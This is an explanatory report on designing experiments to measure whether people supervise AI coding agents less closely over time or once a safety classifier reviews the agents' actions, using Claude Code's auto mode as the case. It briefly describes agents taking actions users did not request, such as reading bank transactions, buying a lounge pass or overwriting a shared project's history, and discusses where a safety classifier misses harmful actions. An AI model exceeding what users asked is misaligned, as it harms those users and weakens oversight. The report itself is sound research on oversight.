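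An experiment can measure the effect of experience directly by adding a **post-period**, in which both groups get the same product after the trial. In an invented example, two randomly chosen groups each click on 10% of the ads they see. For 90 days, one group sees twice as many ads, and its click rate falls to 6.6%. Both groups then see the normal number of ads. The control group still clicks on 10%, but the other group clicks on 8.6%. Since the groups now see the same number of ads, the 1.4-point gap comes from what they experienced during the trial. The other 2 points of the earlier drop were an immediate response to the extra ads.

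The trial can take months, and its result is available only after it ends. People may also start to unlearn during the post-period, so the gap should be largest at the beginning.

The **cookie-cookie-day design** shows learning while it happens. It is named after cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a browser. One group of browsers gets the extra ads throughout the trial. Each day, Google also draws a new random sample from a large pool of browsers that otherwise see the usual number of ads, and gives it the extra ads for that day only. Both groups see the same ads on the same day, so any difference between them comes from what they saw before.

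| Day of the trial | Click rate, extra ads since day 1 | Click rate, extra ads that day only | Effect of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0 |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.0% | −0.8 points |
| 60 | 7.8% | 9.0% | −1.2 points |
| 90 | 6.6% | 8.0% | −1.4 points |

In this example, a holiday raises everyone's click rate on day 60. An analyst who followed only the first group would think people had started to recover from ad blindness, but the comparison shows that ad blindness was still growing. Every 30 days, the effect moves half of the remaining distance to its final value of −1.6 points, so a 90-day trial measures seven eighths of the final effect. Hohnhold and colleagues found that curves of this shape, with the same learning rate, fit ten real changes to Google's ads reasonably well. Their studies usually lasted about three months.

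The original paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), mainly found that what people learn depends on the quality of the ads they have seen or clicked. Poor ads made them click less, while relevant ads that led to good pages made them click more. Google then cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years. It introduced one of these cuts over ten weeks, adding 10% of traffic each week and keeping some users on the old version for comparison. According to a passage quoted in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (Gwern, 2017), each group's click rate jumped when it got fewer ads and then kept climbing, so the gaps between earlier and later groups showed the effect of learning.

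Habituation can't explain why people clicked more after seeing better ads. If permission prompts work similarly, users may learn to read them more closely when most prompts concern real risks. This is uncertain because Google's predictions covered the number and ranking of ads, and Hohnhold and colleagues found the effects of user interface changes much harder to predict.

### Lost identifiers, departures and products that adapt

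Long experiments have their own problems. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, discuss four that they encountered at Microsoft: unstable cookies, survivorship, selection bias and trends that only appear real.

Someone who deletes her cookies looks like a new user and may be assigned to a different group. If a quarter of the supposedly long-exposed group had only just joined it, a true learning effect of 1.4 points would look like about 1.05. Analysts can include only browsers that were in the trial from the start, but people who never delete their cookies may not be typical.

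Some critics asked Hohnhold and colleagues whether their results were only an artifact of long-lived cookies. The researchers replied that an artifact wouldn't explain why ad quality predicts the size and direction of the effect. They also found that larger changes had larger effects, and that comparisons where they expected no effect showed none. This is good evidence that the learning is real, although lost cookies could still make it look smaller than it is. Agents usually require an account, which is more stable than a cookie.

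Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they can differ later if the treatment drives some people away. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, simulated a streaming service that starts showing ads between streams. The ads made more people leave, so the total clicks expected from each user fell by 0.70. Clicks per active user did not reveal this loss, since the effect on them was positive in the first week (0.32) and close to zero in the long run (0.02).

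They recommend judging a change by this total, which counts users who leave as zero. That makes sense for revenue but could mislead a safety researcher. If a safeguard annoyed some users so much that they quit, the total number of dangerous actions approved would fall, even though nobody was supervising more carefully. It is better to report both how many people stayed in each group and how those people supervised.

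*Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro and colleagues, 2023) shows that the cookie-cookie-day comparison is also biased when the product adapts to each user. For example, a search engine may show different ads to someone who has ignored earlier ones. The long-exposed and one-day groups then see different products, so the gap between them combines the effect of user learning with the effect of personalization. The paper proposes experiments that also vary the personalization.

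Saved rules cause the same problem with agents. If developers who have had a classifier for three months have saved more rules than those who get it for one day, the two groups will see different prompts. The company could suspend the rules for a few randomly chosen sessions in both groups, or give both groups identical test prompts.

### Estimating learning from an ordinary trial

The cookie-cookie-day design requires a large pool of users and changes to the experiment software. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, propose a method that Microsoft can apply to its ordinary trials, with one treated group and one control group. They compare how much each group has changed since the first day:

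learning = (change in the treated group) − (change in the control group).

In the ads example, the treated group falls from 8.0% on day 1 to 7.8% on day 60. If the control group rises from 10% to 11% because of the holiday, the estimate is −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 points, the same as before.

This works only if learning is the only thing that changes the treatment's effect over time. Suppose holiday shoppers find the extra ads unusually useful, which adds 0.6 points to the click rate of everyone who sees them. The treated group is then at 8.4%, and the estimate becomes 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 points, half the true value. The cookie-cookie-day comparison would still be right, because the one-day group's click rate would also rise, from 9.0% to 9.6%. Sadeghi and colleagues think distortions this large are rare. Such distortions may be more common with agents, since a new model released during a trial can change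 how often a classifier blocks something.

Sadeghi and colleagues describe a trial in which Microsoft's news page replaced a button that opened Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers, who stopped the experiment early, think people had clicked repeatedly because they expected the button to open Outlook.com. If users interrupt their agents more often just after a safeguard launches, the cause may likewise be confusion that fades as they learn, rather than greater vigilance.

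Which method is more precise depends on when people enter the trial. In a 14-day simulation by Sadeghi and colleagues, with a true learning rate of 0.33, their Microsoft method gave an estimate of 0.34 with a standard error of 0.05. A version of Google's design gave 0.58 with a standard error of 2.1, because it split the same users into many small groups. Simionato and colleagues found that Google's design was more precise when users arrived throughout the trial. The Microsoft method's margin of error was about 40% wider because it used only the users present at the start. Combining comparisons from every arrival date cut the margin of Google's design in half. A coding agent with many new users each week is closer to the case where users arrive throughout the trial.

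### Choosing at random when people start

All these designs measure experience with a particular change. To measure experience with the agent itself, a company could admit people from a waiting list in random order. For example, it could admit half of the applicants in January and half in April, then compare the two groups in July. The date is the same for both groups, and chance alone decided who joined first.

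This experiment could distinguish the three explanations that fit the invented company's data equally well. If experience adds 3 points a month to auto-approval, the January group will be 9 points ahead in July. If it adds 2 points a month, as in the mixed explanation, the gap will be 6 points. If only calendar time matters, there will be no gap.

The gap could still include an effect of starting with an older version of the agent. The January group may have learned to distrust the model when it made more mistakes, and stayed distrustful after it improved. Some April applicants will also have lost interest or practiced with a rival agent while they waited. The design raises little ethical concern if the company has to limit access anyway, although the people it admits first will use the less tested product.

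If an agent is already open to everyone, the company can randomly encourage some users to practice more. For example, it could give free usage to a random half of its new users. If they complete 30 sessions in their first month while the other half complete 20, and their auto-approval rate is 1 percentage point higher, each extra session raises the rate by 0.1 points. This assumes that free usage affects supervision only by giving people more practice. The assumption would be wrong if people also used the free sessions for less important work and checked it less.

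### Assigning the safeguard at random

A company can test whether experience changes how users respond to a safeguard by grouping users by tenure and randomly assigning the safeguard within each group.

| Tenure | Auto-approval without classifier | With classifier | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 month | 20% | 21% | +1 point |
| 1 to 6 months | 28% | 34% | +6 points |
| Over 6 months | 40% | 40% | 0 |

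Within each band, the two groups have the same tenure on average, joined at the same times and use the same version of the agent, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate any drift. But the rise from 20% to 40% among users without the classifier and the differences in the last column may still reflect who joined early or stayed. The classifier may have no effect on experienced users because they have stopped checking, or because those who stayed never checked much.

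Developers on the same team may share settings and advice, so a classifier given to one could change how another supervises. Gwern faced a similar problem when testing banner ads on a personal website, since a reader put off by an ad might not share the page with others. Gwern therefore switched ads on or off for the whole site in random two-day blocks and measured total traffic. Two days is too short for people to learn to rely on a safeguard, but a company could assign the classifier to whole teams instead of individuals. The estimate would be less precise because people on the same team tend to behave alike.

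The trial can end with a period in which everyone gets the classifier. If people who have had it for three months auto-approve 39% of their sessions and those who have just received it auto-approve 35%, the 4-point gap comes from the first group's earlier exposure. Removing the classifier from everyone would instead measure how well people cope without it once they have learned to rely on it. But that would expose them to harm when they might be least prepared, so that version should be run in a test environment.

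A company could adapt the cookie-cookie-day design by running the classifier in the background for one day for a small random sample of the control group. Comparing this sample with long-exposed users would measure the effect of exposure separately from tenure, calendar time and changes in who joins. In the earlier example, exposure to the classifier added 0.3 points a month, or 1.8 points after six months. If auto-approval varies between users with a standard deviation of 40 points, the experiment would need about 7,700 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. That is feasible for a popular agent, and the result wouldn't depend on how smoothly cohorts change over time.

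### Holding the safeguard back from new users

Random assignment within tenure bands doesn't show how people like Ben would have turned out if they had never had the classifier. To learn that, the company has to withhold the classifier from some people starting on their first day. Online platforms do this with other features. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a nine-year experiment on Facebook that kept a random 0.5% of users free of ads. In a presentation of the study, Collis explains that Facebook keeps such groups to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes.

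People who go without a safeguard may lose their files, a much greater loss than going without ads for nine years. Suppose 7,700 new users go without a classifier for six months, each runs 20 sessions a month, and 1 session in 5,000 ends in damage that the classifier would have prevented. They would run 924,000 sessions and have about 185 avoidable incidents.

Withholding a safeguard is therefore easier to justify if nobody yet knows whether it works, the users consent, and they keep their existing protections. The company should also decide in advance how much harm would end the trial. If the company couldn't have given everyone the safeguard at once, launching it gradually in random order avoids much of the difficulty. With ten weekly groups, as in Google's launch, the first group has the safeguard for nine weeks before the last group gets it. After that, everyone has it, but the company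 can still compare people who have had it for different lengths of time.

### Telling some users about it

None of these trials shows whether people supervise agents less closely because they feel protected. To test that, a company can run the same classifier for two randomly assigned groups and tell only one group about it. A third group has no classifier and is not told about one.

| Group | Auto-approval |
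|---|---|
| No classifier | 30% |
| Classifier, not told | 31% |
| Classifier, told | 36% |

In this invented result, the classifier adds 1 point even for users who haven't been told about it. Knowing about it adds another 5 points, which is risk compensation in the everyday sense. A company that compared only the first and last groups would find a 6-point difference and couldn't tell how much of it came from users knowing about the classifier.

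Users who haven't been told about the classifier may notice blocked actions or hear about it from colleagues, which would make the effect of belief look smaller over time. An announcement can also affect behavior in ways other than reassurance, for example by reminding people that an auto-approve setting exists.

A complete design would have a fourth group that is told about a classifier but doesn't have one. This group would show the effect of believing in the protection without having it, but the researchers would have to lie to people about their safety while they do real work. A simulation with no real files could include such a group if the researchers explained the deception afterwards. With real users, the company can give groups different but true information. It could tell one group that the classifier blocks most dangerous actions, and tell the other group both this and that it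 missed 17% of them in a test.

### Measuring attention with test prompts

A company could measure whether users would catch a dangerous action by adding harmless test prompts, like those in Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers, to any of the trials above. If the company also admitted users at random from a waiting list, the prompts would show whether months of experience make people less attentive. The prompts should appear at the same point in a session for both groups. If each person sees one prompt, and 14% of newer users and 10% of experienced ones refuse the command, the company needs about 1,000 people in each group to detect the difference. It should also record who never reached the test prompt.

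Test prompts can't measure the attention of someone who has turned prompts off. They also affect the attention they measure, because a user who learns that one was a test may read the next few more carefully. That is a reason to use very few per person. A fake command that appears to delete a database could alarm someone or interrupt urgent work. Users should therefore agree in advance to occasional tests, learn afterwards which prompts were tests, and know that their employer won't see their individual results.

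Random assignment also makes the earlier tests for habituation easier to interpret. The company could give a random half of users a two-week break from prompts, then send everyone test prompts to see whether those who had the break catch more of them at first. Those users would still need protection during the break, so a classifier could check their agents' actions, or the company could limit the agents to actions that are easy to undo. If users know about the classifier, they may come back trusting the agent more, which would hide some of the recovery from habituation.

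Changing the prompt's appearance for a random half of users is safer, because everyone still gets prompts. If the company changes only the color or layout, not the wording, users are less likely to think the new design signals new risks. Neither test shows whether users' attention declined over months or over a single busy week, unless the company also compares users who have been using the product for different lengths of time.

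### A trial of user-written permission rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent in a single session. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and errands, which took about 11 minutes. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

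One group approved or rejected every action. For another, an AI model let 8 necessary actions through and referred the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones, to participants. The last group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing for each whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
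|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| AI model reviews first | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in blocking between the rules and approving every action was statistically reliable, but the difference between the rules and the AI model was not.

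The approval rates in the last column aren't fully comparable. People who chose "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, which would leave the more permissive people to answer them. This can't explain the whole gap, because there is also a 20-point difference in the blocking rates, which count every unrequested action, including those that rules blocked automatically.

Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, so they read the prompts less carefully. Yan can't test this explanation because the groups differed in several ways. Participants who wrote rules didn't report feeling more in control than the others, which is some evidence against the explanation.

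Comparing the other two groups is a cleaner test of risk compensation, because both saw prompts for all 7 unrequested actions. People who knew that a model was handling some actions had a blocking rate about 6 points lower, but Yan's other comparisons have a standard error of about 6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The assignment was also not completely random, because Yan first assigned people to all three groups and then recruited more only for the group with rules. Among the 94 participants from the first stage, the rules did even worse, blocking 25 points less than approval of every action. This suggests that the later recruits didn't cause the result, although only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

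Everyone in the trial was new to the simulated assistant, so the trial shows only how newcomers respond to each design in their first few minutes. It can't show how supervision changes as people gain experience. With more use, people might replace "ask first" with firmer rules, or they might tire of the prompts and approve even more.

The session can't reliably show changes over its 11 minutes either. In the group asked to approve or reject every action, people approved 88% of the unrequested actions in the morning scene, 35% in the afternoon and 29% in the evening. This drop could come from practice or from differences between the actions. The only unrequested action in the morning was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while those in the evening included posting publicly about the trip and reading private messages. Yan used two orders of actions but kept each action in the same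 scene, so the two effects can't be separated. To measure the effect of tenure, researchers would have to bring the same people back over several months and randomly assign the actions to sessions.

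## What can the August 2026 change of Claude Code's default setting show?

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). A classifier now reviews most of the actions that users previously had to approve. The change is a good case for the methods described so far because it reached many people on a known date and other customers some weeks later. But it removed prompts and added protection at the same time, and Anthropic changed much else in the product that summer.

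### Who got auto mode, and when

Some users could turn on auto mode months before it became the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview for Team plans on March 24. An administrator had to approve auto mode first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic added the Pro plan in the week of May 18 and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in early June. All users had access by July 10.

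After the August change, people who had never chosen a default began starting new sessions in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), those who had chosen another default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. Defaults managed by an organization stayed the same. Enterprise customers and developers who pay through the API still had to turn auto mode on themselves.

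That exception lasted about six weeks. On September 25 and 28, Anthropic extended the default to every plan and provider, for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The November entries in Anthropic's *Release notes* list no further change to the default, and its *Choose a permission mode* still describes auto mode as the starting mode.

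### The comparison of flagged sessions

Before the change, Anthropic compared real sessions in the two modes from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10. A 0 meant an action that was easy to reverse, such as overwriting a scratch file, and a 7 meant an action like deleting rows from a production database. The model also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

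Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested. The users were working on their own projects, so the result avoids the main weakness of the test with 1,053 paid testers, who had nothing at stake.

Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded. The difference would be more than four times its standard error with 1,000 sessions in each mode, but chance could easily explain it with only 100.

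The percentages also depend on which sessions the system flagged. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 flagged sessions in each mode, and auto mode would have been no safer. The system might flag auto mode sessions more often because they run longer, or because it also flags sessions in which the classifier blocked a dangerous attempt. If it flagged auto mode sessions less often, auto mode would be even safer than the published figures suggest.

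It is also hard to determine which actions the user requested. After a block, Claude sometimes asks the user for permission. If she agrees in writing, the grading model may count the action as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. If a user in manual mode clicks "yes" on the same command, the grading model may count the action as unrequested because she wrote nothing.

People also chose their mode in May and June, and those who chose manual mode probably differed in experience from those who chose auto mode. In an invented example, serious harm appears in 9% of flagged sessions from new users and 1.5% of those from experienced users, whichever mode they use. If new users account for 64% of the manual sessions and 12% of the auto mode sessions, the averages are exactly 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode. Differences this large are unlikely, so experience probably doesn't explain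 the whole gap, but it could explain some of it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder and riskier work, which would narrow the gap.

The agents may also have differed, because auto mode worked only with newer models, while people in manual mode could use older ones that may have made more dangerous mistakes. Because the Pro plan got auto mode partway through the period, Pro users' sessions from early May could only appear in the manual group.

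Even if the two groups had been identical, the comparison wouldn't show whether auto mode makes users less careful. It measures the harm that gets past the classifier and the user together. In the earlier notation, *s* is the classifier's catch rate, *c* the users' catch rate without it, and *c′* their catch rate on what it misses. If the agents attempted equally many dangerous actions in both modes, then

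(1 − *s*)(1 − *c′*) / (1 − *c*) = 2.4 / 6.3 = 0.38.

Suppose users in manual mode catch 30% of dangerous actions. Three very different situations would then produce the published result.

| Classifier catches | Users catch in manual mode | Users catch in auto mode, of what the classifier misses | Change in users' care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 47% | More careful |
| 62% | 30% | 30% | None |
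| 70% | 30% | 11% | Much less careful |

### Which measures survive the change

Anthropic does not appear to have published an analysis of how users' care changed after August 14, but it could do one with its own data. The first step would be to choose measures that mean the same thing before and after the change.

| Measure | What auto mode does to it | Comparable before and after? |
|---|---|---|
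| Approval rate | Removes most prompts and leaves unusual ones | No |
| Share of sessions without prompts | Raises it by design | No |
| Interruptions | Moves some objections from prompts to interruptions | Yes, if counted per action and sorted by reason |
| Rejected plans | Leaves the approval of plans to the user | Yes, together with the number of plans |
| Switches of mode | Changes the mode that people switch from | Only partly |

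Comparing approval rates before and after the change doesn't reveal whether users became more careful, because the remaining prompts are so different from the earlier ones. According to Anthropic, they include commands that might delete critical folders and actions for which the user has written an "ask" rule. Users also take over approvals after repeated blocks. They could reject 3% of prompts before the change and 20% after it without having become more careful.

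Interruptions are more useful, but the company should count them per 100 agent actions rather than per turn. Suppose a user interrupts 5% of turns and each turn contains 10 actions, so she interrupts 0.5 times per 100 actions. If auto mode lengthens her turns to 20 actions and she still interrupts 5% of them, her rate falls to 0.25 per 100 actions, while her rate per turn stays the same.

Users' reasons for interrupting the agent also matter. The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and doesn't check whether the agent has chosen a sensible design. Users may interrupt fewer dangerous actions because the classifier has already blocked them. If they also stop correcting bad designs, they may be relying on the classifier for something it doesn't do. The company has already used Claude to sort interruptions by reason, so it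 could count these two kinds separately.

Users still decide whether to accept a plan, but those who start in auto mode may ask for plans less often. Suppose a group used to review 20 plans per 100 sessions and reject 8. If it now reviews 10 and rejects 4, its rejection rate is still 40%, but it rejects half as many plans.

Switches between modes also need careful interpretation, because users had to leave manual mode to get fewer prompts before August 14 and have had to leave auto mode to get more since then. The most informative switch is therefore from auto mode back to manual mode before risky work, which shows that the user doesn't trust the classifier with everything. A switch from auto mode to the mode that bypasses all checks can't be risk compensation, because the user is giving up the protection.

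### New users

The company can then compare new users before and after the launch at the same level of experience. It should group them by plan and by the month they joined, because the plans got auto mode on different dates. For example, it could measure interruptions in each user's eighth week. People who joined by June 12 finished that week before the announcement on August 7.

People who joined in late August are a poor comparison group. Anthropic's *Changelog* records a bug, fixed on August 28, that made Claude Code start in manual mode the first time it was launched on a new installation, even if the account's default was auto mode. People who joined in September are a better comparison group, and they reached their eighth week in late October and November.

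Suppose interruptions in the eighth week rose by 0.05 per 100 actions with each monthly cohort, reaching 1.15 for people who joined in May. If that trend continued, the rate would be 1.35 for people who joined in September. If the company observes 1.20 instead, the new default has lowered interruptions by 0.15 per 100 actions, provided that the trend would have continued without the change and the same kinds of people joined.

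Not everyone uses the default, and some earlier users had already turned auto mode on. If September's joiners use auto mode in 80% of their sessions, and would have used it in 30% on the earlier trend, the new default moved 50% of sessions into auto mode. The effect in those sessions is then 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 fewer interruptions per 100 actions. This assumes the default affects supervision only by changing the mode people use.

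If each cohort between March and July included more early adopters of auto mode than the last, the drift also contains some of auto mode's effect. The company can check by estimating drift separately for Pro users who reached their eighth week before May 18, while auto mode was still unavailable on their plan. But September's joiners came at least five months after the last of these cohorts, so extending the estimate to them would magnify small errors.

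### Long-standing users

The company can compare how each existing Claude Code user behaved shortly before and after the change. The comparison should include everyone who hadn't chosen a default by August 7, including those who later left auto mode. Selecting only the people who stayed in auto mode would leave out those who disliked it.

Enterprise users whose administrators hadn't turned on auto mode can show how much supervision changed for reasons other than the new default. Suppose interruptions rise from 1.0 to 1.3 per 100 actions on the Pro plan and from 1.0 to 1.1 among these Enterprise users. Subtracting the Enterprise rise of 0.1 from the Pro rise of 0.3 would leave 0.2 as the effect of the new default. The two groups can have different levels of supervision, but other changes in the product must affect their supervision in the same way.

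Some increase in interruptions is likely even if users are only as careful as before, because those who can no longer object at a prompt have to interrupt the agent instead. An increase therefore would not show that auto mode had made people more careful, and it would not rule out risk compensation.

The company should report these results separately by how long people have used Claude Code. Someone who started in July still approved most actions manually, while someone who started a year earlier may have saved rules that let most commands run without asking. For the second person, the change removes fewer prompts and adds a check on commands that her broadest rules used to allow. But the long-standing users who had never chosen a default aren't typical of long-standing users, since those who found the prompts most annoying had probably changed their settings already.

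### Users who had already turned prompts off

The best test of risk compensation involves people whose default was the mode that bypasses permission checks. Moving to auto mode gives them protection but removes few prompts, because they hardly saw any before. If they watch the agent less closely afterwards, the loss of prompts can't be the reason.

These users kept their default unless they accepted the offer to switch. Those who accepted may have been more worried about accidents, so the company should compare how everyone who received the offer behaved before and after it. If different people received the offer on different days for reasons unrelated to their behavior, those still waiting for it can serve as a comparison group.

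The company also needs to compare the same kinds of actions in both periods. After the switch, the classifier blocks many harmful actions before the user can react to them, and the ones that remain may be harder to notice. The company can correct for this by running the classifier on the records of earlier sessions, since Anthropic designed it to read only the user's messages and the agent's actions. For each period, it can then take only the harmful actions that the classifier misses and count how many the user stopped or immediately reversed.

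Suppose users stopped 15% of these actions before the offer and 12% afterwards, and people who accepted the offer account for 40% of the actions. If the offer affected only those people, their stopping rate fell by 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 percentage points. With 2,000 such actions in each period, the overall 3-point drop would be nearly three times its standard error.

A study would need a very large sample of sessions to find that many harmful actions. The sample should be random, since using sessions flagged for review would bring back the earlier selection problem. The actions are also difficult to grade, because a user who lets one run may have wanted it. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly permit overwriting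 a shared project's history.

### Model releases and other changes

Anthropic records many other changes around the launch that could affect the same measures.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 becomes the default Opus model | How often the agent needs correcting |
| August 7 | Auto mode's checks stop counting toward usage limits on some plans | Early switches to auto mode |
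| August 13–14 | Helper agents run in the background by default, and newer models lose their to-do lists | How easily users can follow the work |
| August 26 | Prompts for shell commands offer a one-key switch to auto mode | Switches of mode |
| August 28 | The offer to make auto mode the default waits until users finish typing | Accidental acceptances |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 arrives, and the classifier gets a new rule | Mistakes and blocks |
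| September 17–23 | A new key sends a message by interrupting the agent, then changes to let its work continue | The count of interruptions |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 arrives, and the default model on Pro moves from Sonnet to Opus | How often the agent needs correcting |

No new Claude model appears in the list between July 24 and September 1, so a model release is unlikely to distort a comparison of the weeks around August 14. The company could compare the twelve days from July 24 with the twelve days from August 14. Both periods cover the same days of the week and end before the one-key switch arrived. It should compare sessions that used the same model. The Enterprise comparison can remove the effects of the helper agents and the missing to-do lists if those changes reached both groups at the same time.

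Twelve days are enough to detect an immediate reaction but not a gradual one. If users take two months to start relying on the classifier, the company has to include data from after the September model releases, and by then Enterprise users also have auto mode. Its estimate then depends much more on the trends it assumes.

To see how misleading these other changes might be, the company should repeat the calculation for false launch dates, when the default didn't change, including some when it released a new model. If interruptions typically move by 0.3 per 100 actions after a model release, a change of 0.2 in August isn't convincing evidence that the new default had an effect. The dates when auto mode became available as an option aren't suitable, because some people started using it then.

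### What different results would mean

No single measure can identify risk compensation, but some combinations of results would be much easier to explain than others.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People who already bypassed prompts stop fewer of the harmful actions that the classifier misses, starting when they receive the offer | Risk compensation |
| September's joiners stop fewer of these actions than earlier cohorts' drift predicts, and the same kinds of people are joining | Risk compensation, or less practice at spotting danger because they saw few prompts |
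| Care declines with tenure along the same curve before and after August, with no jump or bend | Habituation or earned trust, unrelated to the change |
| Users who lost their prompts interrupt more often | Neither, since they may only have moved their objections |
| The approval rate falls | Neither, since the remaining prompts are different |
| Enterprise users without auto mode change by the same amount in the same weeks | Neither, since something else in the product probably changed |

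The third result would not distinguish habituation from trust. Studying users who return from a two-week break could help, but the company would need to compare them with users who took similar breaks before August, because those who return after the change also find a different default.

A result of no change would also be hard to interpret, because people who bypass prompts may already have been taking so little care that it could hardly fall. The same analysis might find a large effect among people who used to read every prompt, but for them the effect of losing the prompts is hardest to separate from the effect of feeling protected. To separate the two, the company would have to give randomly chosen groups of users different true information about how well the classifier works.
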